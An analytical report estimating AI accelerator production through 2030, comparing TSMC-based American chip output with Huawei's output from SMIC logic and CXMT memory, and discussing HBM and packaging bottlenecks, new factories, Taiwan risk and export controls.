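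Epoch AI estimates TSMC's wafer output by dividing the revenue TSMC publishes for each process by a typical wafer price. For the last quarter of 2025, $8.0 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter. The method becomes unreliable when prices change. For the third quarter of 2026, it gives about 650,000 wafers, a rise too steep to be plausible unless higher prices explain part of it.

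Forecasts also have to account for production delays. Epoch assumes that a logic die leaves the factory about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. For HBM, it allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing the chip. A factory that reaches volume output in autumn 2028 will therefore add very little to the 2028 total.

### Which component runs out first

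Packaging was the first bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the four companies' share fell to about 85%. The figures below are wafers per month at the end of each year.

| Year-end | CoWoS capacity |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
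| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026, Epoch AI | 90,000–110,000 |
| 2026, TrendForce | 120,000–140,000 |

TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) reports the higher figure from the research firm TrendForce. It also reports that the packaging shortfall would shrink from 20% of demand to 10% over 2026.

Memory became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. The four American designers bought about 66% of the world's HBM in 2024 and 90% in 2025, partly because export controls shut out Chinese buyers and partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. It reports that all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and that some customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. It also reports that HBM rose from 52% of the four companies' spending on chip components at the start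 of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

Memory makers' profits are further evidence that HBM is scarce. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's was 68%. Memory makers also profit from a shortage of ordinary DRAM, so the margin doesn't reflect HBM scarcity alone. But Nvidia has tested Rubin Ultra with less memory than Rubin, which is hard to explain if memory is easy to get.

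Logic has been the easiest of the three. The four designers used only 10–12% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. They now have less room to do this because Rubin uses the same 3 nm process as many of those products. TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process that has reached its capacity target, but in April 2026 Wei announced that it would for 3 nm, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). In July, an analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer chips was 30–50% above supply. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big".

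HBM was therefore probably the main limit in 2026, with packaging close behind and the supply of 3 nm wafers tightening. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and in October that TSMC still could not meet all the demand, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. He welcomed a rival packaging method from Intel because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

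Reported shortages can exaggerate real demand, since customers who fear being short ask for more than they need. Wei said he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC assumes that real demand is lower than the total requested, and it sends staff to check that data centres are being built so that its chips don't end up in storage.

### Total output in 2026

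Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 total at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Google and Amazon add a good deal to that, but nobody publishes their totals. There are two ways to estimate them.

The first method is to count chips. Epoch estimates that Amazon's production of Trainium2 chips grew about 17% a quarter in 2025, from about 210,000 in the first quarter to 335,000 in the last, and it projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. For Google, Epoch starts from a revenue forecast by Broadcom, Google's partner, and estimates about 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 261,000 to 628,000. At their published speeds, the two companies' chips for that quarter come to about 1.1 million H100e. If the total kept growing by 17% a quarter, Google and Amazon would add 5.7 million H100e over the year. The true figure is probably higher,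 because Amazon is moving to Trainium3, which is nearly twice as fast.

The second way starts from memory. Epoch assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If the four American designers together take 90%, as they did in 2025, then Google, Amazon and AMD get 38%. Were they to get as much compute from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, they would produce

$$23 \times \frac{38}{52} \approx 17 \text{ million H100e.}$$

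This is an upper bound, because their chips do less arithmetic per gigabyte. Trainium2 does about half as much.

Total output of American-designed chips in 2026 is therefore between 29 and 40 million H100e, and Nvidia's share is between 58% and 80%. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone leaves out at least a fifth of that output. American companies will own less than these production totals, because some of the chips go to customers in Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere.

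### The new factories

TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction or planned, including packaging plants, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, up from $41 billion in 2025.

That 50% budget rise will buy less than 50% more wafers. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that 2 nm capacity costs substantially more per unit to build than 3 nm capacity. In July, Wei gave rising tool prices as the second reason for raising the budget, after demand.

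The table lists the main sites. The TSMC dates come from the company's October 2026 earnings call and Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The other dates are those the companies had announced by early 2026, and some may have changed since.

| Site | Product | Announced | State | Volume output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2 nm logic | before 2022 | Operating and expanding | Late 2025 |
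| TSMC, Tainan | 3 nm logic | 2026 | Two new factories | First half of 2027 and first half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona 1 | 4 nm logic | 2020 | Operating | Late 2024 |
| TSMC, Arizona 2 | 3 nm logic | 2022 | Built, installing tools | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, Arizona 3 | 2 nm class logic | 2024 | Under construction, tools from September 2027 | No date |
| TSMC, Arizona 4 | 2 nm class or newer | 2025 | Preparing the site | No date |
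| TSMC, Kumamoto 2 (Japan) | 3 nm logic | 2024 | Under construction | 2028 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido (Japan) | 2 nm logic | 2023 | Pilot line | 2027 |
| Samsung, Taylor (Texas) | 2 nm logic | 2021 | Fitting out | 2026, originally 2024 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5 (Korea) | Mainly memory | – | Restarted construction in late 2025 | 2028 |
| Intel, Arizona Fab 52 | 18A logic (2 nm class) | 2021 | Operating | Late 2025 |
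| Intel, Ohio | Logic | 2022 | Under construction | 2030 or 2031, originally 2025 |
| Micron, Idaho | DRAM | 2022 | Under construction | Mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju M15X (Korea) | DRAM for HBM | 2024 | Installing tools | 2026 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin (Korea) | DRAM | 2019 | Under construction | 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | 2024 | Early construction | Second half of 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Chip packaging | 2023 | Under construction | Early 2028 |

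Few of these companies publish planned capacity, but TSMC did for its first two Arizona factories. In 2020 it announced 20,000 wafers a month for the first, and in 2022 it said the two together would make more than 600,000 a year, which leaves about 30,000 a month for the second.

The gap between announced and operating capacity is largest in the United States. In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, but Wei gave no schedule for the extra factories. The company has also said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond will eventually be in Arizona, but has not given a date. At the end of 2026, it had one Arizona factory in volume production.

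Past projects suggest how long the remaining factories will take. TSMC's first Arizona factory and Intel's Fab 52 each took about four and a half years from announcement to volume output, and TSMC's second Arizona factory will take nearly five. Samsung's Texas factory missed its original date by at least two years, and Intel's Ohio site is running five or six years late because Intel slowed construction while it lacked customers and money.

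TSMC builds much faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years later. It is also converting 5 nm tools there to make 3 nm wafers, which needs no new building. Wei said TSMC puts most of its new capacity in Taiwan because the sites are next to its existing ones and can progress quickly.

As a rule of thumb, American logic factories announced after 2023 will probably add nothing to output before 2029. Arizona's third factory is a borderline case. If it takes about three quarters to go from the arrival of tools to volume output, as the second is expected to, it would start volume output in the middle of 2028 and deliver few finished chips that year.

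Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build with Tesla and SpaceX, has a more ambitious schedule. Observer reports that Musk wants a test chip by June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits the dates are very uncertain. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. Wei says TSMC would have to run any shared factory, but Musk wants Terafab to run its own. Wei thinks a newcomer needs about five years, and the history of the other sites supports that estimate.

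### Where the growth to 2028 comes from

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to grow about 4.3 times, from 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. More of that growth comes from better chips than from new factories.

The average Nvidia chip in 2026 is worth 3.9 H100e, since most are still Blackwells. Epoch expects Rubin Ultra to make up most of the 2028 output, and at its median speed that chip is worth 9.6. The number of chips then has to rise from 5.9 million to about 10.4 million:

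$$4.3 \approx 2.5 \text{ (H100e per chip)} \times 1.8 \text{ (chips)}.$$

Better chips account for about 61% of the growth and greater volume for about 39%, measured on a logarithmic scale because the two factors multiply. If Rubin Ultra turns out to have four compute dies and twice the speed, this result would barely change, because each chip would also use twice as much silicon.

If each wafer yields 17.5 finished chips, Nvidia needs about 28,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 49,000 in 2028. Some of the extra 21,000 wafers a month could come from TSMC's second Arizona factory, the only new American site likely to make many wafers for Nvidia by then. Samsung has promised its Texas factory to Tesla, and Intel's Fab 52 mostly makes Intel's own processors.

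Suppose the second Arizona factory averages half its planned capacity over 2028, or 15,000 wafers a month. Apple and others will want many of them. The split then depends on Nvidia's share:

| Source of growth, 2026–2028 | Nvidia gets a quarter of Arizona 2 | Nvidia gets half |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 61% | 61% |
| More output in Taiwan and Korea | 32% | 25% |
| New American sites | 7% | 14% |

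Even 7% may be too high, because an extra Arizona wafer raises output only if there is HBM and packaging to go with it, and memory may still be the limit in 2028. The United States will make almost no HBM by then. Micron's Idaho factory will make DRAM from 2027, but the company makes its HBM in Asia, and SK Hynix's Indiana plant will open too late to add much.

Taiwan's and Korea's shares of the growth in chip output can't be separated, because every chip needs Taiwanese packaging and most also need Korean memory. If either country stopped expanding production, the number of chips would stop growing too.

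The forecast asks a lot of the memory makers. Epoch assumes that Nvidia's share of HBM will fall from 52% in 2026 to 44% in 2028. If each chip carries as much memory as in 2026, world HBM output would have to rise by a factor of

$$1.8 \times \frac{52}{44} \approx 2.1$$

in two years. The market doubled in value from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, so this is possible, but much of that expansion depends on SK Hynix and Samsung finishing factories on time. If HBM output grew only 1.5 times, and Nvidia couldn't cut the memory on each chip, it would ship about 7.5 million chips instead of 10.4 million, or 72 million H100e.

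Packaging should be less of a problem. Packaging 10.4 million chips takes about 80,000 wafers a month at 12 packages per wafer. If Nvidia keeps the 58% share of capacity it had in 2025, TSMC will need capacity for about 137,000 wafers a month. TrendForce expects TSMC to have about that much by the end of 2026. On Epoch's lower figures, capacity would need to grow by another 37%.

Larger packages would raise the requirement. The largest package TSMC plans for 2027 is 9.5 times the area of one exposure, and only five would fit on a wafer because large squares leave unused space around its round edge. TSMC is developing a version that uses rectangular panels, which Wei said in July needed about another year to mature.

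TSMC's forecasts provide a partial check. In January it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, and in July Wei said growth would be stronger than that. At 57% a year, revenue would grow 2.5-fold in two years. Nvidia's 1.8-fold growth in wafers, combined with 3 nm prices about 14% above 5 nm prices, accounts for 2.0-fold growth. The rest could come from Google and Amazon growing faster than Nvidia, price rises, and spending on packaging.

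### If Taiwan's output stopped

Factories outside Taiwan also insure against a war or blockade, since China claims the island. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85–95% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, most of it in Taiwan. If Taiwanese output stopped in December 2026, TSMC's Arizona factory would still make about 20,000 wafers a month, or 5–6% of the world's supply. Including Samsung's and Intel's factories, roughly 10–20% of the world's most advanced logic capacity would survive.

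AI chips use so little of that capacity that even this could go a long way. Suppose the American government made TSMC give the whole Arizona factory to Nvidia. The production formula, with Blackwell's 2.3 H100e per chip, gives

$$20{,}000 \times 17.5 \times 2.3 \times 12 \approx 9.7 \text{ million H100e a year,}$$

or about 42% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

Without Taiwan, almost none of Arizona's output could become finished chips at first, because TSMC sends its Arizona wafers to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant, and Amkor doesn't expect to start production at its own Arizona plant until early 2028. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico and Samsung has some in Korea, but Nvidia would have to redesign and test its packages before using those lines. Production of leading American AI chips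 would therefore fall close to zero for many months, while unpackaged dies accumulated in Arizona.

By the end of 2028 the position should be better. With the second factory at full capacity, Arizona could supply enough dies for about 65 million H100e a year, two thirds of Nvidia's expected output, if every wafer went to AI chips. Packaging them all would take about 80,000 CoWoS wafers a month, more than TSMC's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Each 10,000 packaging wafers a month outside Taiwan would preserve

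$$10{,}000 \times 12 \times 0.90 \times 8.84 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ million H100e a year.}$$

American resilience in 2028 depends more on how many wafers the Amkor and TSMC packaging plants in Arizona will handle than on the number of new logic factories, but neither company has said what that number will be. Packaging capacity is also cheaper and quicker to add than logic capacity. TSMC spends 70–80% of its budget on advanced logic and 10–20% on packaging, testing and mask making combined. It increased its CoWoS packaging capacity almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which is less time than it needs to build one factory in Arizona.

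Memory is less exposed, because SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM in Korea. But Micron makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan, and a war could also disrupt shipping and energy supplies to Korea and Japan.

The chips already in American data centres would keep running. If the United States added nothing while China doubled its compute every year, a lead of 7 to 1 would fall to 3.5 to 1 after one year and disappear in just under three. China's compute would probably grow more slowly, because the Nvidia chips it buys and rents also come from TSMC.

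Taiwanese output could also fall without a war. Observer reports that TSMC has begun looking for equipment that uses fewer rare-earth components, in case China restricts exports of them. Wei told analysts in January that he worried first about electricity for TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and then about power for his customers' data centres.

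## Estimating what Chinese factories can produce

Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory has lasted into 2026 because Chinese companies cannot legally buy it from the three firms that make nearly all of it. A forecast of China's AI chip production therefore depends mainly on SMIC, which makes the logic dies, and CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, which is trying to make the memory.

### Logic dies from SMIC

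Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025) put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called the estimate conservative, and it leaves out the factories Huawei is building for itself, which were not yet making chips in volume. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

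The table applies the production formula to 10,000 wafers a month at each company.

| | Nvidia Rubin at TSMC | Ascend 950 at SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 137 |
| Die yield | 65% | 40% |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 2 |
| Packaging yield | 90% | 80% |
| H100e per chip | 8.84 | 0.51 |
| Chips a month | 175,000 | 219,000 |
| H100e a month | 1.55 million | 0.11 million |

The 137 comes from the same geometric approximation as before, for a 400-square-millimetre die, and the 80% is Epoch AI's assumption for Huawei's earlier chips. SMIC's wafers yield 25% more chips than TSMC's but only a fourteenth as much compute.

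At this rate, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 need about 4,100 wafers a month. Huawei's 430,000 older 910Cs would need another 6,600 if SMIC made all their dies, though TSMC made some of them. Together, the two chips would use less than a fifth of SMIC's advanced capacity. If SMIC gave Huawei every advanced wafer, Huawei could make about 16 million 950s a year, equivalent to 8 million H100s. That would be only a third of Nvidia's 2026 output.

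The 40% yield is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, who say 80% is usual. The article doesn't give the die size. If the 40% is for dies as large as the 950's, it is close to the 35% implied by Epoch's phone-chip example. If it is for phone chips, the exponential yield formula implies that only 7% of 950 dies work, and Huawei would need about 24,000 wafers a month to make its 950s.

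That more pessimistic reading is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' estimate that SMIC would make enough dies for about a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs in 2025. At the same defect density, only about 1% of those larger dies would work, and SMIC would have needed five times its entire advanced capacity to make enough of them.

Without EUV, SMIC needs extra exposures, which reduce its output. A layer that takes four exposures occupies a scanner four times as long as a layer that takes one. If each extra exposure spoiled 1% of the dies, 30 of them would spoil 26%. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

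Not everyone agrees that China has spare logic capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC used 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026 (The Standard, *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*). Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage in 2027, lasting until mid-2028 or later (Global Times, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

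Both views can be right, because phone processors use the same production lines as AI chips. Patel and colleagues say SMIC gave AI chips a fairly small share of its wafers in 2025 because small phone dies yield better and make more business sense. With government backing, Huawei can probably get the wafers it needs, but a small chip designer may not be able to.

### Memory from abroad and from CXMT

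Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls. Chinese companies ended up with about 13 million, according to Patel and colleagues.

Epoch AI worked out how much of this memory was left for 2026. The 13 million stacks of 16 GB hold 208 million GB, and Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of that, or 166 million GB. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million GB, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 910Cs at 128 GB each, assuming the same rate of packaging losses.

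Epoch adds 150,000 910Cs because it believes smuggled memory let Huawei save part of its stockpile in 2025. It inferred the smuggling from jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative. On this estimate, the stockpile runs out in 2026.

CXMT is meant to replace it. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that the company runs three factories of about 100,000 wafers a month each and plans to build enough new ones to pass 600,000. Nearly all of this capacity makes ordinary DRAM. CXMT has started making HBM3, which South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

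CXMT's next product, HBM3E, has a yield of 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, published in October 2026, reported that limited production would begin within two months.

Stacking makes high yields difficult. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* reports that an HBM chip can have about 3,000 vertical connections, and that CXMT has had trouble making them and aligning the layers. Defects compound across layers, as they do in stacked logic. If the eight layers of a stack fail independently, a 27% yield implies that each layer succeeds 85% of the time, while SK Hynix's 70% yield implies 96%. CXMT's yield could therefore rise quickly, since a success rate of 92% per layer would make half its stacks usable. At 85% per layer, only 14% of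 twelve-layer stacks would work, which helps explain why Epoch expects the first 950DTs to carry eight-layer stacks and 96 GB instead of 144 GB.

Profit may also slow CXMT's move to HBM. The company's gross margin was 85% in the first half of 2026, when it was selling ordinary DRAM during a shortage, and its share prospectus lists no HBM project, according to Tom's Hardware. CXMT gives up some of that income with each wafer it moves to HBM, and most of the wafer becomes scrap at present yields. But the company has received $2 billion from a state investment fund, and the government wants HBM.

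### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on the memory in each chip. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip in H100e.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
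| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

Epoch's own total is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, or a ratio of 26 to 1.

Half of the chips are 950PRs. Huawei describes their memory as HBM of its own design and doesn't say who makes it. Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because a photograph shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM and because it has half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory.

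The 950PR also undermined an earlier forecast. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, which is meant for prefill.

Huawei's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM amount to about 120,000 H100e in 2026, and counting only those chips makes the ratio nearly 200 to 1. That ratio measures how far China is from replacing foreign HBM, but it leaves out six sevenths of the compute that Huawei will produce.

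### Why the ratio falls while the chips fall behind

For later years, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch assumes Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, because other Chinese designers will compete for it. It also assumes XMC will make a tenth as much as CXMT, all for Huawei. The XMC assumption is doubtful, since Tom's Hardware could find no confirmed production on XMC's line.

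With Epoch's five-month delay for HBM, the wafers behind Huawei's 2026 chips went into production between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was still ramping up steeply and was far below 30,000 wafers a month. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would give four times Epoch's estimate.

Epoch then splits the gap in output into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{Nvidia's compute}}{\text{Huawei's compute}} = \frac{\text{Nvidia's usable HBM}}{\text{Huawei's usable HBM}} \times \frac{\text{Nvidia's compute per GB}}{\text{Huawei's compute per GB}}$$

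| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute | about 200 | about 100 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

Nvidia's lead in usable memory shrinks by a factor of 6.6, while its lead in compute per gigabyte grows by a factor of 3.4. The ratio of Nvidia's total compute to Huawei's therefore drops by about half, even though each Huawei chip falls further behind.

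The memory gap can close quickly because CXMT starts with almost no HBM capacity. If that capacity rises steadily between the year-end figures, CXMT will start about seven times as many wafers for 2028 chips as for 2026 chips. Huawei gets a smaller share of the 2028 wafers, so it receives 6.4 times as many. Yields must also improve by a factor of about 1.6 for Huawei's usable memory to grow roughly tenfold. Nvidia's memory supply grows only by a factor of about 1.6 in the same period.

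By contrast, Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory rises, because its average chip becomes about 2.5 times as fast by 2028 while memory per chip falls from 288 GB to about 256 GB. Huawei's doesn't rise, because its next generation of chips adds memory about as fast as computing speed.

The halving of Nvidia's lead depends on how much memory CXMT can supply. If Huawei's memory supply grew fivefold instead of tenfold, the ratio would stay near 200 to 1, and Huawei would make about half a million H100e from Chinese HBM in 2028 instead of nearly a million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Nvidia's lead stays above 20 to 1.

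Epoch expects Chinese HBM to yield nearly one million H100e in 2028, barely more than the 880,000 Huawei makes from all sources in 2026. If nothing else replaced the foreign stockpile, Huawei's total output would stay almost flat while Nvidia's grew 4.3 times, and the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's would rise from 26 to about 100. The ratio halves, from 200 to about 100, only if the 2026 figure excludes Huawei chips made with foreign HBM.

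The true figure for 2028 will depend on how many chips Huawei makes with slower memory. Epoch found no plans for more such chips in Huawei's roadmap, but the roadmap Huawei announced in September 2026 includes the 960PR, which has a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. Each million 960PRs would add about a million H100e. To hold the ratio at 26, Huawei would have to make roughly 2.9 million of them in 2028 on top of its HBM chips.

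Smuggled memory could also raise Huawei's output. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply would raise the company's 2028 output to 11 million H100e, about 11% of Nvidia's. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch calls the quantity implausible.

### The optimistic case for 2030

Chinese memory could matter much more after 2028. Epoch AI modeled an optimistic case in which China's DRAM factories reach 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, compared with an outside estimate of 1.4 million. If 30% of those wafers went to HBM, China would make 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the level at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100 equivalents in 2030.

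Even if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level of nearly 100 million, it would be about seven times Huawei's. If Nvidia's output instead grew 50% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would be 12 to 19 times Huawei's in 2030. Either way, the gap would be far smaller than 100 to 1.

Epoch had to guess the speed of the Ascend 980, the chip Huawei would be selling by then. Its guess implies about 8 PFLOPS in FP8. Huawei has since announced 7.2 PFLOPS, and using that figure barely changes the result.

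SMIC could become the limit in this case. Fifteen million H100e would take about 3.7 million Ascend 980s. If each 980 needed six dies the size of the 950's and yields were the same, the chips would use more than 40,000 wafers a month, over half of SMIC's projected 2027 capacity.

### The other Chinese designers

Huawei's domestic rivals include Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren, Baidu, MetaX and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head. Some design GPUs, general-purpose processors like Nvidia's, while others design ASICs, which are specialised for a narrower range of work. Cao (2026) reports in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* that the large technology companies prefer ASICs. Alibaba's chief executive expects the company to train its Qwen models increasingly on T-Head's chips, according to Hindustan Times.

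Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the compute produced in China, but two market estimates in Hindustan Times together suggest half. Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated that Huawei had a fifth of China's market for AI processors in 2025, and the bank UBS estimated that all domestic chipmakers had 40%. Market shares may count chips or money instead of compute, which could explain the difference.

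If Huawei makes 80% of Chinese compute, the whole industry will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. If it makes half, the total is about 1.8 million. American designers will produce between 29 and 40 million, or about 16 to 36 times as much. The ratio for Nvidia and Huawei alone is 26 to 1, which falls within that range.

In Epoch's model, Huawei's rivals get a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 35% in 2028. If they get as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei does, all Chinese chips made with Chinese HBM would provide 1.3 times Huawei's compute in 2026 and 1.5 times in 2028. Counting only Huawei therefore slightly understates how fast China's domestic industry is growing.

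T-Head and Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could put it in commercial chips in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. But more chip designers using this memory does not increase its supply. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20–50% in 2026 as memory costs complicated their plans to make more chips.

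### More hopeful forecasts for China

*Escape Velocity* (2026), by the American research firm Futurum, predicts that by 2028 further export controls will no longer constrain Chinese AI. The prediction depends on SMIC making 5 nm chips at production yields by the end of 2027 and CXMT making HBM4 by 2028. The report also cites the growth of Huawei's AI chip revenue from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and a roughly twentyfold rise in CXMT's quarterly revenue over a similar period. China has plenty of electricity and engineers, and Futurum argues that Chinese chips only need to be good enough for inference, not as good as Nvidia's best.

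The last argument is reasonable, but the forecasts for factories now look too optimistic. Futurum wrote in May 2026 that CXMT was shipping equivalents of HBM3E that year. In October, CXMT was still preparing limited production, and most of its stacks were failing. To make HBM4 in volume by 2028, CXMT would have to solve its yield problem and move up a generation in about two years.

Revenue figures also leave uncertain how much Chinese factories can produce. Futurum's estimate of Huawei's sales in one quarter works out to $19 billion a year, but Huawei was preparing for about $12 billion in 2026. Much of Huawei's growth up to 2025 also came from TSMC dies and Korean memory that it can no longer buy. CXMT's revenue growth came from ordinary DRAM, whose price has soared.

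UBS expects Chinese firms to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, according to Hindustan Times. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will reach nearly 90% of the high-end market as early as 2026.

When imports are falling, a rise in domestic chips' share of the Chinese market is weak evidence that output is growing. If Chinese firms make 1 million chips and import 1.5 million, domestic chips have 40% of the market. If imports then fell to 100,000, that share would reach 91% with no increase in production. China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to encourage buyers to choose domestic chips, so some of the increase in domestic share comes from this policy.

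### Whether export controls slow China's chip industry

Memory is the clearest case of export controls reducing output. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for all the dies that SMIC could produce, but only about 300,000 with Chinese memory. The larger number is probably too high, because even at a 40% yield, those chips would take 34,000 wafers a month, more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity. But half as many 910Cs would still give Huawei about twice the compute it will actually produce in 2026.

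Chinese officials seem to agree that HBM is the bottleneck. In trade talks in 2025, they asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

Some argue that export controls help China's chip industry because Chinese buyers who can't get foreign chips have to buy local ones, and their money pays for new factories. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, describes SMIC as having a captive AI market as a result, and its revenue grew 36% in a year. Chinese toolmakers have gained as well, going from less than a tenth of the country's tool sales in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, by Bernstein's estimate in Hindustan Times. Bernstein expects 52% by 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

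Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, concludes from SMIC's results that China's shift to domestic chips is irreversible whatever the United States does. If so, US export controls cannot be the only cause of the shift. Patel and colleagues note that China's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls, and the Chinese government's limits on Nvidia imports also help local firms.

Revenue and market share show that export controls, together with Chinese policy, have increased investment, but yields and chip counts show that the controls have also reduced how much advanced compute China makes. So far the extra investment has done little to relieve the HBM shortage and has helped least in lithography. The controls almost certainly leave China with less compute through 2028 than it would otherwise have. Their net effect after 2030 is much harder to judge, because the new Chinese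 toolmakers may have caught up in some manufacturing steps by then.

Weak enforcement has made the controls less effective. The US announced the HBM rules a month before enforcing them, which let Samsung ship millions of stacks. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match American rules on chipmaking tools six months late or not at all, so Chinese factories order years' worth of tools in the meantime.

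### Chinese lithography and the MATCH Act

China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a prototype EUV light source of just over 15 watts in the autumn of 2026. The company needs another three to five years to commercialize it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

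ASML's history gives a rough idea of how far China has to go. ASML's early machines exposed wafers with up to 11 watts in 2012, and it was using 250 watts in mass production by 2018. At the same pace, China would reach that stage in about 2032. Langdao also seems to measure its power at the plasma, before the losses that ASML's figures include, which would make its source weaker than the number suggests. A full machine also needs precise mirrors and wafer stages. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that a Chinese EUV prototype exists but has not made any chips.

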